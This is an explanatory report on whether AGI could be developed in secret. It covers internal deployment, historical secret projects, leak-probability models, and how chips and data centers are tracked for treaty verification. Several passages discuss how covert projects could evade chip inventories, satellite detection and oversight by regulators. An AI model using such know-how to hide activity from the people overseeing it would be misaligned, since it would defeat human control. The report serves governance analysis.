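# Secret AGI development: how plausible it is, and who would have reasons to hide it

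## What would it mean to develop AGI in secret?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do the whole range of human intellectual work. Several large companies are openly trying to build it. They launch products and publish test results and safety documents, but they mostly decide for themselves when to disclose what their newest systems can do. "Secret AGI development" can therefore mean two things. A developer might hide that the project exists at all (existence secrecy), or it might be known to outsiders but hide how capable its best systems are (capability secrecy).

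*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats capability secrecy as the default. It gives AGI a good chance of arriving before the decade ends, and predicts that for some months only a few teams, the company's leadership and its security staff would know about it. The essay allows that this could be wrong if an AGI had to learn continuously from millions of customers, because its developer would then struggle to conceal it. The forecast comes from people who argue against secrecy, and much of it depends on terms that writers use differently.

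### AGI and the machinery behind it

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts that Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", and that Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. People have since used it for very different levels of ability. AI Futures Project has a demanding definition, under which an AGI is at least as good as the best human experts at all cognitive tasks. A single system would have to match the best tax lawyers at tax law and the best chip designers at chip design.

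Other definitions are less strict. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured by adapting human intelligence tests across ten abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57% on this scale, including 0% for storing long-term memories. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND, defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A firm could secretly have a system that meets only one of these weaker definitions and still truthfully deny that it has AGI in the strict sense.

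Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, and when widely used products include it. They doubt that controlled tests can always establish when the capability first exists. A developer might therefore have AGI for a while without being sure of it.

If AGI comes, it will presumably come from the work that now produces frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, without any fixed threshold of size or computing power, and treats its boundary as a moving one. The boundary can move within months. Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.6 model as a frontier model in February 2026, and by April was describing a successor, Claude Mythos Preview, as significantly more capable. When the best model is unreleased, outsiders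 cannot tell where the frontier lies.

Developers train these models by running very large amounts of data through them and adjusting their internal numbers to improve their outputs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published account of the model's abilities and risks, lists its training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Anthropic then trained the model further to act as an assistant.

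All of this takes compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. It requires specialized chips, plus the data centers and electricity to run them, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains. OpenAI's computing fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

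Power is an imprecise measure of computing capacity, though, because newer chips do more work per watt and firms buy different brands. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion relies on chips' specifications, and their real performance can differ.

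Once a model works, its developer can use it for its own work, whether or not the public can use it too. This is called internal deployment. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased model, "Model 2", for coding and data generation, and that it had no plans to release it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

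Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "internal deployment". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reserve the term for systems available exclusively inside the developing organization. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that this leaves out too much. It focuses on whether a model performs privileged tasks, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research or infrastructure, which a model can do while also serving paying customers. It calls models that nobody outside can use "unreleased models" and treats their risks separately. The broader definition suits the question of secrecy better, since a company may be open about a product without disclosing what the same model does in its own laboratories.

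The internal-external gap is the distance, in time or capability, between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. AI Futures Project guesses that developers typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first appears. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview came six weeks after the model's first internal use, though the capability may well have existed before staff got access. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some gaps never close, because a provider may use a model in-house for its entire lifetime and never offer it to the public.

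A delay of a few months before launch could matter to everyone, not only to competitors as in most industries, because AI models can do AI research. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do that research and so speed up their own improvement. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes one version, a "takeoff period" that starts when an AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for acceleration at AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The company judged in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but said it was less confident in that conclusion than for any earlier model. If the model had crossed the threshold, nine months of silence would have covered as much progress as eighteen months at the old rate.

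### What is secret, from whom, and for how long

In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) observed that writers on government secrecy had concentrated on the content and purpose of secrets and neglected their structure: how many people know, what sorts of people, how much they know and how soon. He calls a secret deep when a small group of officials conceals the fact that it is concealing anything, and shallow when the public understands that officials are withholding a particular piece of information. Most real cases fall between the two.

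Pozen's distinction was about states, but it applies fairly well to companies. An AGI project that nobody had heard of would be a deep secret. So would a covert project, whose builders deliberately conceal its existence, for example to evade an international agreement. Unreleased models at today's firms are much shallower secrets, since anyone who follows the industry assumes the next model is already running.

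Describing AGI development as secret requires specifying what is hidden, from whom, and for how long. A developer could hide the project's existence, its location, its methods, or the capabilities of its systems. It could hide these from the public, rival developers, its own government, or foreign intelligence services. The table gives one combination for each thing that could be hidden.

| What the developer hides | From whom | For how long | Example |
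|---|---|---|---|
| The project's existence | Voters and most legislators | Until August 1945 | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs |
| Its location | Foreign intelligence services | Until they find the site | Hypothetical: a state announces an AGI program and classifies the whereabouts of its data center |
| Its methods | Rival firms | Indefinitely | The exact mix of training data for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic treats as proprietary |
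| Its systems' capabilities | The public | 30 days, from internal use to a leak | Claude Mythos in February and March 2026 |

A project can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, as AI Futures Project notes, so a foreign rival knew more about it than the legislators who had a constitutional claim to know. The essay expects the same pattern with AGI, and predicts that Chinese intelligence would find out regardless of what the American public was told. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, asserting that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. The claim comes from advocates of much tighter security, so it deserves some discount. If it is even partly right, though, a company's silence keeps information from its own country's voters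 more than from its adversaries.

The Mythos row shows the opposite arrangement, a famous company with a hidden capability. Anthropic staff had an early version from February 24, 2026. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a draft announcement turned up in an unsecured data store on March 26, and that the company then confirmed it was testing what it called its most capable model to date. The secrecy wasn't sinister, since the draft was part of a planned launch and a few early-access customers already had the model. But the public didn't know about the model for a month, and learned of it only because the draft was exposed by accident.

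Governments can be uninformed without anyone deceiving them. Kwon and Casper explain that when a company releases a model, users report on it, researchers analyze it, and journalists and competitors scrutinize it. A model used only inside the company gets no such scrutiny, so regulators learn what the company chooses to disclose. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos to outside testers, including government organizations, before publishing the model's system card. Such testing may let a government know more than its citizens do, but it depends largely on the company's willingness.

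The distinctions also affect what counts as evidence. A satellite photograph of a new data center can show that a project exists and where it is, but not how good its models are. A leaked test score can show how good a model is without revealing where it was built. People who say that nobody could build AGI in secret and people who say that it may be happening already could both be right, because the first group usually has the buildings and electricity bills in mind and the second usually means the models.

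### From a small team to very large data centers

In the 2000s and early 2010s, people who worried about AGI often imagined that a small group with a decisive idea would build it, perhaps on ordinary computers rather than in data centers. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered building AGI itself and keeping its advances unpublished. Hardware hardly posed a problem in this scenario, so skeptics instead asked where such a group would find researchers it could trust and why donors would pay for work they were not allowed to see.

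The compute used to train a model has doubled roughly twice a year since the early 2010s, according to a figure cited in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. At that pace, it grows roughly a millionfold in ten years. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 show the five leading American developers it tracks each using between 615,000 H100-equivalents (SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company) and 1.74 million (OpenAI), with wide margins of error. Even so, these firms do not hold most of the world's AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

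So the question shifted from whether an unknown group might surprise the world to what well-known companies already have internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported a debate at both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

The AI Futures Project essay reverses its writer's earlier opposition to announcing AGI milestones, which was based on the belief that announcements would make rivals race harder. The essay now holds that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and recommends telling the public what the latest systems can do while keeping the models themselves out of terrorists' hands.

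Four kinds of actor come up in these debates. Governments and their intelligence agencies can classify a project and fund it with public money. In the United States, an official body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Large firms now train the frontier models in data centers they own or rent. Independent inventors, alone or in small teams, would have to succeed with far less compute, as people assumed they could in early discussions. Groups concerned about safety withhold work because they think others would misuse it or rush ahead with it, and their members may work at a small nonprofit or a very large company.

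## How well have large secret projects been hidden in the past?

Governments have hidden projects with tens of thousands of staff from the public, in some cases for decades. The Manhattan Project is the usual example, cited both by people who think an AGI project could stay hidden and by people who think spies would get into it. Three other cases are about as informative: Britain's wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, the invention of public-key cryptography at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the Soviet biological weapons program.

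### Four secret projects

About 130,000 people worked on the atomic bomb, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. The project began in 1942, and the American public first heard of it in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima. Most of the workforce did not know what they were making. In 1944, officials briefed a handful of congressional leaders but did not tell the rest of Congress, partly because they feared it would cut off the money, as AI Futures Project notes. Harry Truman learned the details only when he became president in April 1945.

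Information about the Manhattan Project leaked constantly. The project's official history records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, and about 100 suspected cases of espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South alarmed the security staff by preaching about the energy in uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it was harmless.

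*The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints a Cleveland Press story from March 1944, written by a reporter who had just been on vacation in New Mexico. The story described a guarded "mystery city" called Los Alamos with 5,000 to 6,000 residents and named J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge. It also repeated local talk of tremendous explosions and a theory that Oppenheimer was building a beam to stop aircraft engines. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept the story from spreading further. Germany and Japan seem to have done nothing with the article, which Wellerstein attributes largely to luck. The Soviet Union did work out what the project was, and it also had spies inside, including Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, their reports helped the Soviets develop their own bomb by 1949.

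Bletchley Park had fewer people and stayed secret much longer. At its peak, nearly 10,000 people worked there and at its outstations, reading German messages that the senders thought were unbreakable. The German military never found out. The British public learned of it in 1974, when the government lifted its ban and a former intelligence officer, Frederick Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret*. By then the secret was 35 years old, and thousands of veterans had spent most of their working lives without telling their families what they had done in the war. Soviet intelligence had known since the war, because one of the codebreakers, John Cairncross, was passing it decrypted messages.

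The GCHQ secret involved only a few mathematicians and their superiors. In 1970 James Ellis showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical ways of doing it in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ told only its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA). Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford independently published one method in 1976, and three researchers at MIT found Cocks's method a year later. GCHQ stayed silent until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. The agency hid its work for 27 years, but it had the invention to itself for only about six.

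The Soviet biological weapons program comes closest to a covert project aimed at evading a treaty. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the decision to expand the program to the end of 1971, months before Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and counts the program as a violation from 1975, when the treaty took effect. The program employed around 65,000 people, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. More than half of them worked for Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical agency.

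Biopreparat hid what its buildings were for, but not the buildings themselves. It used two layers of cover story, described in slides from the University of Maryland (2013). The "open legend" was that an institute did civilian work, which was true of about 15% of the work. Staff with some clearance heard the "closed legend", that the work was defensive. Only a third group officially knew that it was offensive. At the virus institute Vector, that group was 30 of 4,200 staff. Igor Domaradski, one of the program's senior scientists, scoffed at the idea that the others could have failed to guess.

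In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western analysts doubted this, but the dispute was still unresolved when Russia let a team of foreign scientists visit in 1992. Western governments learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons program in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. He described a program ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to FAS. The two governments did not announce this and told Moscow that they wanted to settle the matter quietly. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen times over the next two years that they pressed Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister about it. Gorbachev knew about the program but denied it, and his successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted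 it in 1992 under American pressure.

Of the four secrets, only the Soviet one came out because insiders talked. The United States revealed the bomb by using it, and Britain chose when to release the other two. In all four cases, a foreign government knew years before the public did and kept it secret.

### A formula for leaks

People who dismiss conspiracy theories often argue that someone would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on this. His formula for a group of constant size is:

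L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

L is the chance that the secret has come out after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's chance of revealing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all of them keep the secret for a year, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one reveals it. Grimes treats that as the yearly rate of a Poisson process, the standard model for rare, independent events.

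To estimate p, Grimes took three scandals that insiders had exposed and assumed that each secret had reached a 50% chance of failing by the time it was exposed. The first was PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance program, which Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. Using the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 as N gives a p of 4.09 in a million. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld effective treatment from Black men with syphilis. Grimes counted 6,700 people and 25 years, which gives 4.20 in a million. The third was unsound forensic science at the FBI, where 500 people and six years give 245 in a million, sixty times the PRISM figure. Grimes used the lowest of the three estimates to be as generous as possible to the conspirators.

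The table applies his formula to projects of four sizes, with his lowest and highest values of p.

| People who know | One year, lowest p | Five years, lowest p | One year, highest p | Five years, highest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 20% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 18% | 60% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 81% | 63% | 99% |

For a project of 1,000 people, the five-year risk of exposure is 2% under one of Grimes's estimates and 66% under another. His formula also caps the chance of exposure within a year at 63%, even for a million people who are all certain to talk, because the term in square brackets cannot exceed 1.

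The original paper contained a plainer mistake, which a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out within days. Grimes had also modeled groups that shrink as their members die. For these he multiplied the whole elapsed time by the latest, lowest rate of leaking, so the chance that the secret had already come out went down as the years passed. The reader compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the product with an integral that adds up the changing rate over time:

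L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds)

The two versions give the same result for a group of constant size, so the correction doesn't affect the table. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the corrected form with the same lowest value of p.

The value of p is the bigger problem. Grimes could only measure secrets that had come out, which makes secrets look harder to keep than they are. He conceded that this might bias his estimate upward, but thought that his generous headcounts more than made up for it. High headcounts do lower the estimate. If only 300 people at the NSA really understood PRISM, p would be a hundred times higher than he calculated. Nobody knows which error is larger, and three cases are too few to settle it.

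The formula is also unrealistic because it applies a single average rate to every member and treats their decisions to talk as independent. A typist and a program director know different things and run different risks, and colleagues tend to share their reasons for silence. If everyone believes in the project, a thousand people may be hardly more likely to expose it than a hundred, but if that belief collapses, several may talk in the same month.

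Grimes also assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that leaks often achieve nothing, and supports this with Grimes's own example of NSA surveillance. The AT&T technician Mark Klein revealed his company's cooperation with the surveillance in 2006, and the NSA employees Bill Binney and Thomas Drake also raised the alarm before Snowden did. Snowden succeeded because, unlike them, he brought documents. Hagen's wider purpose is to stop people from dismissing conspiracy theories out of hand, but one can accept this objection without sharing that purpose.

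The Manhattan Project supports him. Even if all 130,000 people had worked on it for three full years, 1,500 leaks would come to nearly four per thousand people per year, roughly a thousand times Grimes's lowest p. Almost none of those leaks gave the public enough information to recognize an atomic bomb. The Soviet program also stayed secret longer than the formula predicts. For 65,000 people and the lowest p, the formula gives an even chance of exposure within three years and less than a 4% chance of lasting fourteen, the time between the treaty taking effect and Pasechnik's defection. The program's survival would be much less surprising if only people with full clearance were counted, and Grimes himself thought that lasting secrets probably owe more to small numbers than to unusually discreet people. The table is best used as a rough guide to how risk grows with headcount, and it can't be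 used to predict how long a particular AGI project would stay hidden.

### How much does silence prove?

Nobody can calculate what share of large secret projects stay hidden, because the ones that are still hidden can't be counted. Hagen takes this point from the philosopher David Coady, who points out that no one can give an example of a secret that is still being kept. A historian listing secret inventions in 1996 would have left out GCHQ's, which was still secret then. We know of the four cases above only because they eventually became public, so they show that long concealment is possible but not how often it works.

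It would be a mistake to conclude that silence proves nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives its weight:

P(project, given silence) = prior × (1 − d) / [prior × (1 − d) + (1 − prior)]

Suppose, only for illustration, that a secret project seemed 5% likely before anyone took the lack of evidence into account, and that outsiders had a 90% chance of noticing a real one by now. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 50 contain a secret project. Outsiders notice it in 45 of those and miss it in 5. They also notice nothing in the 950 worlds without a project. So outsiders notice nothing in 955 worlds, and 5 of those, or about 0.5%, contain a secret project.

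The answer depends heavily on d, the chance that outsiders would have noticed a real project. If d is 99%, hearing nothing lowers the 5% prior to 0.05%. If d is 50%, the probability falls only to 2.6%, and if d is 20%, only to 4%. The prior also matters. Someone who started at 50% would still put the probability of a secret project at 9% after hearing nothing, even with d at 90%.

Leaks alone would rarely justify putting the chance of exposure as high as 90%. With Grimes's lowest p, a project of 10,000 people has an 18% chance of exposure in five years, so five years of silence would lower the estimated probability that such a project exists from 5% to 4.1%. Anyone who thinks 90% is about right for AGI must be relying on other evidence, such as buildings, chip purchases and power use. The chance of exposure also depends on the project's age, since one that began six months ago has had little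 time to be discovered.

The value of d also depends on the observer. In early 1990 a newspaper reader had heard no confirmation of a Soviet bioweapons program, while British and American officials had spent months questioning a man who had helped to run it. For the reader, d was much lower than for the officials, because it had to include the chance that the officials would tell him. Ambiguous evidence complicates things further. The deaths at Sverdlovsk were some evidence of a program, but they weren't proof, because there was an official explanation for them.

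The same rivalry includes a case in which people should have taken a lack of evidence more seriously. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. For a while afterward, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American program continued, which Leitenberg calls incomprehensibly foolish. Soviet intelligence could not find any site for such a program between 1971 and 1992. Twenty years of failure by a capable and motivated spy service was strong evidence that there was nothing to find. Soviet officials still kept telling their own scientists that the American program existed. Leitenberg doubts that the deception influenced the decision to break the treaty, but the belief in a hidden rival was useful for keeping the scientists at work.

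### What carries over to AGI

A secret AGI project could be easier to hide than the Manhattan Project because it could need far fewer people. Most of the Manhattan Project's employees built and ran factories, but an AI developer can buy its chips and rent its data centers, and the suppliers' staff need not know what runs on them. AI Futures Project expects AGI to reduce the headcount further, since AI systems would be doing much of the research. It contrasts this with two Google projects that needed more people and that employees helped expose: Dragonfly, a censored Chinese search engine, and Maven, which analyzed military drone footage. If only 100 people knew what an AI system could do, Grimes's formula would put the risk of exposure over five years between 0.2% and 11%.

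Compartments should also work for AGI projects, at least for hiding capabilities. A company could easily employ thousands of people, as Vector did, and tell only a few dozen what its best model can do. Domaradski's remark suggests a limit, though, because researchers who are good enough to do the work can usually guess its purpose. Compartments can also keep information from the people who are supposed to be in charge. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the bioweapons program was classified even more highly than the nuclear one, because it was about to become illegal, and that very few officials had access. When Gorbachev and then Yeltsin came under pressure to close it, the officers who ran it could mislead both.

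Wartime loyalty is much harder to reproduce. The Manhattan Project's official history, as FAS quotes it, attributes secrecy mainly to "patriotism, loyalty to the fighting men" and an understanding of why surprise mattered. American newspapers followed a censorship code that had no penalties. The war also made it seem normal for a physicist to leave his university for work he couldn't discuss. If a few dozen well-known AI researchers disappeared in the same way today, people would notice within weeks, unless the researchers already worked for a company that published little. Patriotic feeling about competition with China might replace some of the loyalty inside a government project, but it would probably do less for a private firm whose staff can move to a competitor.

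The planners of the atomic bomb could also consider protecting secrets by hiring the people who might reveal them, an option that has mostly disappeared. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, Wellerstein quotes a letter from Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science. Bush favored hiring even scientists who might be security risks, because he thought an oath and close observation would stop them from spreading what they knew. If the bomb began to look practical, he was inclined to bring in nearly every American physicist with relevant knowledge. This was conceivable because few physicists understood fission. People who can train large AI models work for competing companies in several countries, and no single project could hire them all.

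Those competitors make rediscovery likely, as it was for GCHQ. An AI developer that hides a new method has to expect that others, starting from much the same published research, will find it too, probably in less than six years. But the public might not learn of the method even then. Diffie and Hellman were academics who wanted to publish, whereas a rival company might have strong reasons to keep the same discovery secret.

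AGI also differs from the bomb in how its owner would use it. The Manhattan Project's secrecy had to end eventually, because a weapon meant to force a surrender has to be seen. Bletchley Park is the better comparison here. It produced information, which was most useful while the enemy suspected nothing. Before attacking a convoy they had located from decrypted messages, the Allies would often send a reconnaissance plane for the crews to see, so that the enemy would think the plane had found the convoy. A developer that used AGI for its own research could explain its sudden progress just as easily, by crediting its staff.

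## Can the computing power be hidden?

Staff can keep a secret for decades, but an AI project's computers take up space, use electricity and give off heat. This physical evidence is strong for the largest clusters (groups of chips that work together) but weakens quickly as clusters get smaller.

### What a large cluster needs

In September 2024 the world's largest AI data center had a capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts. Other processors, power supplies and network switches bring the total to about 150 megawatts, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership gives a rule of thumb that a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, which would make the total 140 megawatts.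 A fair range is 130 to 150 megawatts, as much as 100,000 to 120,000 average American homes use. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, which the site has to remove.

The spending is also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database puts the cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, so a site of this size would cost about $4.5 billion.

Newer chips get more computing out of each watt, so any test based on a fixed amount of power misses a little more compute each year. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site by compute, has 1.11 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. That is about 85 megawatts per 100,000 H100-equivalents, before cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%.

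The largest sites have grown much faster than chips have improved. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a cluster that led the world two years ago is now less than a tenth the size of the leader. A secret project would be very conspicuous if it had to match the leaders, but much less so if it could manage with the hardware of 2024.

### Counting the chips

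The chips are the easiest part to track because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A factory for frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret.

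Koopmanschap and Barten examine whether governments could enforce an international agreement to limit AI development. They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, ensuring new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They consider the first two technically feasible even if the agreement covers fairly small clusters. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site, and governments could halt production at the few factories that make the chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

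Epoch AI has come closest to a public inventory of AI chips. It estimates how many each manufacturer has sold, using earnings reports, analysts' estimates and news coverage, and assigns the chips to owners. Using these data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, have a known corporate owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace much of this remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster.

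The figures seem to count H100-equivalents, not physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives the same 20.2 million as the world's total computing capacity in H100-equivalents on March 31, 2026. A million H100-equivalents could be as few as 435,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips. The total is out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, and that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. If the untraced share has stayed the same, the untraced quantity has grown considerably.

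An owner missing from the inventory is not necessarily hiding. Epoch AI's "other" category includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, a well-publicized company with 850 megawatts of data centers. It also includes American national laboratories, businesses that buy their own chips, and projects backed by governments outside the United States. Those government-backed projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

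Smuggling causes the opposite error, because a chip with a known buyer may end up with someone else. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Because Nvidia sold these chips to somebody, some of them probably still appear in the statistics under a legitimate buyer's name. The amount of hidden computing power could therefore exceed the million unaccounted for.

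Trade records can expose some smuggling routes, but they are less good at measuring how much is smuggled. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of much larger contracts. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. At the universities' price of about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain about 450 chips, a tiny fraction of Epoch AI's median. Indictments and investigative journalism have uncovered far more, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in total.

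### Finding the building

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's ownership data do not even include the country where the chips are located. To find the buildings that house them, its researchers start with company announcements, news reports and social media posts, and then look at satellite images and permits.

According to Epoch AI, three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation connecting the site to the grid. The generators are usually diesel, and in the United States they normally require an air quality permit. The permit application may include the number and size of the generators, the owner's name and even blueprints.

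The cooling equipment also allows an estimate of how much computing goes on inside:

Power for computing = (capacity of each cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

Total site power = power for computing × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of the site's total power capacity to that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and 1.4 for most others. Dividing the computing equipment's power capacity by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, gives the number of chips.

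One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model used these dimensions to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies 212 megawatts at the industry's standard conversion of three gallons a minute per ton of cooling and 4,396 watts per ton. Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects its figure for computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. It once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size.

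By March 2026, Epoch AI had located 26% of the world's AI compute this way, or 5.2 million of the 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten give 15%, but they apply an older figure to the March 2026 total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the 15% is a share of all the AI compute chipmakers had delivered worldwide by November 2025, when its map covered just 13 American sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* introduces the 15% by remarking that the map probably covers only a fraction of the world's data centers, but the figure measures computing capacity, not the number of buildings.

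By September 2026, the share had risen to 44% across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. The latest estimate is 46% on December 3, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. So a nonprofit that relies mostly on public sources has tripled its coverage in about a year, while the total was growing quickly.

The other 54% isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it recognizes that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. The map also doesn't show that satellites would reveal a large site that somebody wanted to hide, since the owners of most mapped sites applied for permits and put out press releases.

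Even then, researchers usually need a hint about where to look. Epoch AI learned of Amazon's data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, from the *New York Times*. It then searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centers without a lead.

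One of its examples is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A satellite image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units there, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. An analyst could not have told from the image that a data center was planned. Once the location was public, analysts could use images to check the company's claims. Khazna reported in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations.

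Aerial photographs can also reveal permit violations. At SpaceXAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, photographs taken from a plane in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines where the permit allowed 15. The company removed the extra turbines after residents complained. However, the data center's location and owner were already public.

### Why small sites are harder to find

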